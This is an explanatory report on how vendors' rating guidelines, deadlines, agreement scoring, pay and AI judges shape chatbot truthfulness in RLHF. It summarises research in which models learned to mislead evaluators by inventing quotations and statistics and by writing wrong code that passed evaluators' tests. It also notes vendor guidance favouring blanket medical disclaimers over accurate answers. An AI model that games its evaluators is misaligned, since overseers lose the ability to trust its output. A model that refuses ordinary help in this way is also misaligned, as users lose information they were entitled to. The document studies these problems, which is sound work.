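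Mercor suggests that raters write prompts in their own area of expertise, which makes them more likely to be able to judge the answers. But it tells them to avoid yes-or-no questions and very specific ones, because these limit the depth of the response. Open-ended questions produce longer answers with more claims to check. Google's FACTS recall questions instead have short answers, which are easier to check.

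Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for clients, includes sample rules for people who write demonstrations. Answers must be free of "factual, grammatical, and spelling errors". Writers must review their work for clarity, coherence and grammar before submitting it, but the rules include no step for checking facts. Writers can use outside sources if they paraphrase and add their own insights. These are the only conditions, and they prevent copying but don't ensure that a source is reliable.

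The sample style guide also discourages the first person, so a writer who isn't sure of a date can't easily write "I'm not sure when this happened" in the model's response. The writer might put "The exact date is uncertain" instead, but that is a claim about the historical evidence and could be false.

Mercor's sample grading rubric has three levels for factual accuracy:

- **Major errors:** the answer contains significant inaccuracies or false information.
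- **Minor errors:** any inaccuracies don't significantly affect the overall message, or the answer fails to correct a factual error in the prompt.
- **Perfect:** the answer has no inaccuracies and corrects any in the prompt.

Depending on how strict they are, reviewers could count any wrong date as "false information" or call most wrong dates minor. The result also depends on how the client combines the grades. One of Mercor's suggestions is to reject any task with a major error. Under that rule, a demonstration that dates penicillin to 1938 would pass if the reviewer called the error minor. Another of Mercor's examples of a minor error is a missing Oxford comma, so the rule would treat the wrong date and the missing comma the same way.

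Mercor also describes a more precise method, in which reviewers tag each error in the text by type and severity. Reviewers would then tag the date as a factual error, which someone could correct. Mercor warns that this method takes more investment in software.

The guide also recommends numbering each version of the instructions and recording which one applied to each task. If a client decided halfway through a project that wrong dates were major errors, nobody could tell without these records whether an early reviewer had missed a wrong date or had correctly passed it under the old rule.

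A client's actual rules can cover accuracy much more briefly than these templates do. A guide for people who rate ChatGPT's answers, quoted in Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), lists "helpful and accurate assistance" among the qualities of an excellent response.

### Scale AI's exposed manuals

In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven of the documents were confidential manuals for Google, some with its branding. They described problems with Bard, such as difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should address them.

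Unlike Mercor's templates, these manuals are tied to a client and a model, so they are potentially better evidence of what Google wanted from Scale AI's raters. But a summary of their subject isn't enough to work out what rule they set for truthfulness. Bard might have answered a complex question poorly because it lacked the facts or because it reasoned badly from correct ones, and contractors would need different instructions for each problem.

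Scale AI began restricting access to its documents after the report, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025).

### Surge AI's safety guidance and website list

Inc. reported that Surge AI, a data vendor whose clients include Google and OpenAI, had left an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" open to anyone with the link. The document gave contract workers instructions on sensitive topics, and Surge AI had last updated it in July 2024.

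The document emphasises professional expertise and consensus on science and medicine. LaMDA's safety objectives had a similar rule, but Surge AI also prohibited all medical advice. When users asked for it, workers were to "serve a punt disclaimer", telling the user that the model can't give medical advice and referring them to a healthcare professional.

How raters judge the eczema question depends heavily on the rules they follow. Under NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines, a rater scored a list of treatments for correctness, and only this rule would have produced any information about whether the treatments were right. Under the 2025 guidelines, a rater would probably have flagged the question as medical advice and moved on. A worker following Surge AI's guidance might have preferred a short disclaimer to an accurate list.

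Surge AI removed the document after Inc. contacted the company. A spokesperson said the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The first claim needs qualifying, because the document was last updated only a year before Inc. published its story. The document was addressed to data workers, but the second claim could still be true if they were labelling data for Surge AI's own experiments. Futurism, which also covered the document, notes that Surge AI's contractors train models such as Anthropic's Claude, but neither publication links the guidance to a particular client's model.

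A second leak from Surge AI did involve a named client, Anthropic. That July, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites for workers fine-tuning its models. Workers could use more than 120 sites, according to *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025), which reproduces part of the report. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* puts the number of banned sites at more than 50. The approved sites included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the banned ones included *The New York Times* and Reddit.

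A list like this could improve accuracy by steering workers towards medical journals and away from anonymous comments. One former GlobalLogic worker alleged that Reddit comments had counted as valid sources for Gemini. But the ban covers *The New York Times* as well as Reddit, and copyright is a more likely reason than reliability for excluding the newspaper, which was already suing OpenAI over the use of its articles. If so, a worker who found a correction in the newspaper would have had to confirm it elsewhere or leave the error in place.

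Anthropic said the vendor, Surge AI, had created the document "without our involvement", according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. Surge AI declined to comment on that point. If Anthropic's account is right, the vendor alone decided which sources workers could rely on when training Claude.

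## How vendors' working practices change what ratings say about truth

Ratings depend on working practices as well as written instructions. Vendors and their clients decide how long raters have, who gets which task, how to score raters' work, what to pay and teach them, and whether they may use AI. As a result, one rater's judgments can be a much better guide to whether answers are true than another's, even when both work from the same definition of a correct answer.

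These practices can make a chatbot less truthful only if they change the ratings and the changed ratings then change the model. Researchers have measured parts of each step, mostly with crowdworkers and small models. Google, Meta and their vendors have not published an experiment that tests how a deadline or pay rate affects a chatbot's answers, so claims about that overall effect are inferences.

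### Time limits

A rater who has no time to check a claim must score the answer based only on what they already know and how it reads. Bard's raters reported deadlines as short as three minutes. The time pressure seems to extend well beyond that project. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. They found that 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time, and 33% did so every week.

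The union tested the questions on its members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may be too high for the workforce as a whole. The survey also measures whether workers thought the targets hurt accuracy, not how many errors they missed. Individual accounts are more concrete. One worker for Digitive, a subcontractor to GlobalLogic on Google projects, described checking facts all day at five minutes a task. A Telus worker said workers might get five minutes to review a three-hour YouTube video.

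How an answer reads can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to change the tone of chatbots' answers. One asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, another for a cautious and uncertain one. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their own labels as the standard.

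The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. A model that admits uncertainty could therefore be rated less accurate even when it is more accurate.

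Hosking and colleagues did not vary the time allowed, so their experiment doesn't show that deadlines cause the bias it measures, though a deadline could plausibly make that bias worse. They also acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

Some evidence suggests that this bias reaches models. In the same experiment, the correlation between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score was 0.68. At a given level of quality, answers from Llama 2-Chat were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command. Hosking and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised Llama's assertiveness more than its quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

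Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the step from ratings to model behaviour more directly. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks:

- A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 people hired through Upwork three minutes to decide which answer was right.
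- A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases of their own.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or very roughly 3,800 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one takes about 16 minutes, so the evaluators could only skim.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on the judgements of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare models. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

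| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judges | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more correct, but the share of their outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming task, so the rise wasn't simply due to less effort.

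Training changed how the models defended their mistakes. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the model defended the wrong answer with a vague argument before training. After training, it invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The evaluator had the source on screen for this groundedness task, but it was too long to check in the time available.

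On the reading task, evaluators also approved wrong answers with complete confidence more often. This could affect training, because Llama 2's margin and NVIDIA's weights both give strong preferences more influence.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now obsolete, so the effect may differ in size for current ones.

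However, these results don't measure the effect of a deadline, because Wen and colleagues never varied it. Deadlines also seem unlikely to be the only cause, since the first reading model learned from judges who had no time limit and its wrong answers still became more convincing. Longer deadlines might help raters catch such answers without stopping a model from learning to write them.

Vendors also have an economic reason to set short deadlines, since they can buy three quick ratings for the price of one slow one. A majority vote of three quick raters can be as reliable as one careful rater, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But when a confident tone misleads one rater, it is likely to mislead the other two, and then the extra ratings add little.

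### Matching tasks to expertise

Specialists can recognise errors that look right to non-specialists, often without looking anything up. Vendors increasingly recruit specialists, but this helps only if the specialists get tasks in their own subjects.

One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had sought experts in specific areas of biology, then, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes Osborne, a journalist who labels AI-generated videos and prompts, as "not using journalism skills at all". Osborne's job mostly involves spotting visual glitches and inappropriate content, so the mismatch between skills and work probably does little harm to accuracy there. It would do more harm if biologists rated legal answers and lawyers rated biology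 answers. Google's 2024 skip rule made this kind of mismatch official policy for some Gemini tasks.

Quality review can also override an expert's judgement. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters, said a non-expert had marked down their response even though they were an expert in business. The worker could appeal, but managers often recommended doing more tasks to raise the average score instead. If the reviewer makes the final decision on a yes-or-no question, the rating is only as accurate as the reviewer's judgement, however much the first rater knew. A reviewer who reads the expert's reasons and defers to them avoids this problem.

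These accounts show that mismatches happen but not how many false ratings they cause. Measuring that would require having specialists and non-specialists rate the same answers and comparing both sets of ratings with the truth. Wen and colleagues list the lack of such a comparison as a limitation of their study.

The programming results suggest that expertise only partly protects evaluators from approving wrong answers. The evaluators knew Python and could run the code, but they still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. The trained model wrote more tangled code, which led evaluators to test it instead of reading it, and its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests.

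Experts are also expensive, and many qualities of an answer can be judged without one. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing raters to suit each. A pharmacist could judge whether an answer about warfarin is right, and a general reader whether it is clear.

The first experiment by Hosking and colleagues supports separating the scores. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, and a different group marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer did. A developer who collected only overall scores would have learned relatively little about accuracy.

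Asking the same person two questions may not separate the dimensions, though. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. They told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but raters still marked these irrelevant answers as less factual, apparently because a bad overall impression affected the accuracy score. Giving the two questions to different people, as Coyne's proposal allows, would avoid at least this source of error.

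### Scoring raters by agreement

Vendors rarely know the right answer to a task in advance, so they often judge raters by whether they agree with one another. This works if careful raters converge on the truth and careless ones don't, but it fails when careful raters share a false belief.

In the simplest case, three raters all believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and mark that claim true. Their agreement is 100% and their accuracy is zero. The same thing can happen across a whole project. Imagine two teams of three, each judging whether 100 claims are true. The members of the first team share misconceptions about 30 of the claims and are right about the other 70. On the second team, each member makes 20 mistakes, which are unrelated to the other members' mistakes. Two members of that team agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is

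$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

| | Shared misconceptions | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 70% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 100% | 68% |
| The majority is right | 70% | 90% |

A vendor that ranked the teams by agreement would choose the less accurate one. If an expert who was right about all 100 claims joined the first team, the expert would agree with the others on only 70, and a rule that removed anyone below 75% agreement would remove the expert.

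Hidden test questions with known answers can easily miss shared mistakes. If a team's misconceptions affect 3% of tasks and the vendor checks ten random tasks, the chance of finding at least one affected task is about 26%. Tests that measure agreement with the developer, such as those Meta used to select Llama 2's raters, can also miss mistakes because the developer's own answers can be wrong.

Agreement is still useful because it is easy to calculate and helps identify raters who click at random, since they agree with anyone else only about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Coyne considers it a suitable check for factual questions, where convergence suggests that raters are tracking a real standard, but not for questions about public preferences, where disagreement may be what the developer needs to know about.

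Low agreement can also identify tasks that need a closer look. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement of 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, which is easy to see, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Even diligent raters can disagree when a task calls for interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of 15 and 20 crowdworkers labelled quotations, and their agreement was low to medium depending on the label. Removing raters who disagree with the majority on such tasks wouldn't necessarily remove the careless ones.

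Deciding whose ratings to keep can change the results substantially. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who answered equivalent questions inconsistently. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

People can disagree about whether an answer is harmful because they hold different values, and there is no answer key to show who is right. Whether an answer gives the correct boiling point, however, doesn't depend on who judges it. The figures therefore show that filtering can change labels a great deal, but not whether it makes factual labels more or less accurate, or how a model trained on the filtered labels would behave.

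Checking people against their own answers also misses errors they make consistently. Someone who firmly believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will say so every time and pass the test. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that they chose prolific crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of quality. This avoids excluding an expert who disagrees with the other raters, but choosing people for their output may favour those who check the least.

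Raters often don't know which method applies to them. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 14% said the standards they had to meet were completely clear, 50% found them somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover the range of answers the job involved. A rater who never learns why a task failed has an incentive to give the answer others are likely to give, even when it is wrong. The survey didn't test whether raters do this.

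### Pay and training

Raters who take time to check claims can earn less per hour. The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, and some workers said they were paid only for the target time, even when a task took longer. Under that rule, a rater on the median wage who spent ten minutes on each five-minute task would earn $7.50 an hour, half what they would earn by guessing within the target time.

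Some payment rules could also lead raters to report too many errors. A former Outlier worker described tasks in which raters had two hours to make an AI fail and earned nothing if they couldn't. A rater who is running out of time has a strong reason to count a borderline answer as a failure.

Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct decisions. On the reading task, a correct decision earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. On the programming task, a correct decision made with full confidence earned $9 and an incorrect one $1. The models still learned to mislead the evaluators. There was no group without bonuses, so the payments may have prevented some mistakes, but they clearly didn't prevent enough. Most vendors would also find this scheme hard to copy, because it requires knowing the right answers. A vendor that doesn't know them can pay bonuses only for agreement, which has the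 problems described above.

Training is supposed to teach raters what to look for. In the survey, 15% of raters found their training highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective. More than a quarter of raters, and 56% of independent contractors, said they weren't paid for training time. One rater at the vendor WeLocalize said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it to avoid paying for it.

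The survey's summary appears to overstate how many respondents regularly received tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. It puts the figure at 87%, but in the detailed results 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month, which adds up to 83%. Since 13% answered "never", the summary seems to count everyone else. The 46% who reported this at least several times a week are a better measure of a regular problem, and still a large share.

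An AI fact checker in Florida put more of the blame on instructions, describing three or four revisions in quick succession and guessing that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Such frequent revisions could lead raters to apply two different standards of accuracy in the same week. Turnover probably makes this worse, since respondents had been with their employer for a median of one year and many were still learning the rules.

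Better training can make raters more accurate, or it can just teach them to give the same answer. The higher agreement on HelpSteer2 after NVIDIA clarified its rules could reflect either. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated raters might reduce the biases they found, but did not test this. Pay and training therefore plausibly affect ratings, but those effects are largely unmeasured, and the effects on models are inferred from them.

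### Raters' own use of AI

Low pay and short deadlines also make it tempting for raters to use a chatbot for their work. Cox's article for 404 Media, published on 22 September 2026, is the original report on raters doing this. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI's projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said that people used AI "all the time" and that being caught was the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

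Nobody knows how common this is. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* repeats an earlier estimate that AI did between 33% and 46% of the work in one study of crowdworkers. Both the models and the rules have changed since then. Cox's interviews can show that this happens at some vendors, but not how often, or whether it is as common on projects for Google and Meta.

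Reviewers have few reliable ways to detect raters' use of chatbots. An internal document forbids them to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, so they look for repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and unusually fast work. They are also not allowed to tell raters what made them suspicious. These clues are mostly in written text, so a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on one leaves almost no trace.

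The effect on truth depends on whether the chatbot is right. Suppose 70% of raters working alone prefer a true answer to a false one. The reward-model formula from the first section then gives the true answer a lead of about 0.85 points. The table shows what happens if some raters stop using their own judgement.

| What some raters do | Share who prefer the true answer | True answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
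| Nothing unusual | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% choose at random | 68% | 0.75 |
| 10% always choose the false answer | 63% | 0.53 |
| 40% copy a chatbot that is wrong | 42% | −0.32 |
| 40% copy a chatbot that is right | 82% | 1.52 |

The second and third rows correspond to another of Cox's interviews. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people rated the same prompts. This seems partly right, since in the table one saboteur among hundreds has almost no effect, and the true answer stays ahead even when 10% of raters are saboteurs.

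When raters copy from a chatbot, many of them may copy the same mistake. Copying also makes them agree with one another, so a vendor that scores raters by agreement could reward them for copying.

The last row is the best argument for allowing AI. A current chatbot has much more information about drug interactions than a rater with no medical training, and a rater who consulted it about warfarin would probably make a better choice than a rater who guessed. Raters get the same help when they use AI secretly, but if a vendor allowed it openly and recorded it, the developer could separate those ratings from independent ones.

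Some vendors have introduced AI tools themselves. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that writers had since seemed to spend a quarter of their day on complaints about quality errors. Google's side wanted proof that the tool, not a writer, had introduced an error, which meant searching through old versions of the text. She said the writers had to fix the errors either way. This is one person's estimate and concerns written content, not ratings, but it shows how hard it can be to tell a person's mistake from a model's when both have worked on the same text.

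### Written rubrics and AI judges

Developers can avoid some of these problems by having an AI judge apply grading criteria written by an expert. The expert then thinks through the subject once, instead of thousands of times under time pressure. An AI judge doesn't get tired or lose pay for being thorough, and it can apply the same criteria to every answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that developers use such judges both to evaluate models and to supply rewards in training, so a judge's mistakes can affect what a model learns.

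The expert's knowledge reaches the model only if the judge follows the rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) checked how well judges' overall verdicts could be derived from their scores on each criterion, and found that many widely used judges did not faithfully apply the rubric. For example, a physician might write that a wrong dose should outweigh good organisation, but the judge might mark the dose as wrong and still score the well-organised answer higher. Factual errors would then count for little, as they had in human overall scores.

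Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reported in October that new guidance from Google describes AI judges as "not objective arbiters of truth". They may favour longer and more confident answers even when those are inaccurate, change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, and score answers from related models too highly. Hosking and colleagues had found the same bias towards confident wording in people.

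Google recommends three ways to audit a judge. The first is to have it score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large variation suggests that the rubric is ambiguous. The second is to compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The third is to use several judges, either by giving each a single criterion, such as factual accuracy, or by having at least two different models score the same output.

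The correction for chance in the second step matters most when errors are rare. Suppose experts find 90 of 100 answers accurate and 10 wrong. A judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches no errors. Another judge catches eight of the ten errors but also rejects ten accurate answers, so it agrees with the experts only 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which NVIDIA also used for HelpSteer2, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For the first judge, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. For the second, it is 75.6%, which gives a kappa of about 0.51. Kappa therefore ranks the second judge higher despite its lower raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges from nine providers and concluded that the usual practice of counting exact matches systematically overstates how well judges can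 tell answers apart.

The other two steps test consistency more than truth. A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, and two models that learned the same misconception from the web will agree about it, just as the three raters did about the Great Wall. Feng and colleagues propose tests that need no human labels. The tests check whether a judge's preferences are stable and logically ordered, so that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This avoids copying human biases, but a judge could pass by consistently preferring the more confident answer.

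Judges' biases have been measured in their verdicts, but the claim that models trained on those verdicts pick up the same biases is mostly an inference. Meta's research on automatic fact-checking is an exception, because it also measured how training on a judge's verdicts changed the model.

Therefore, only one of Google's three checks, comparing a judge with human experts, can add outside information about what is true. It works only if the experts had the time and knowledge to find the errors. If they had three minutes to check an answer that takes fifteen to verify, the judge that agreed with them most would be one that missed the same errors.
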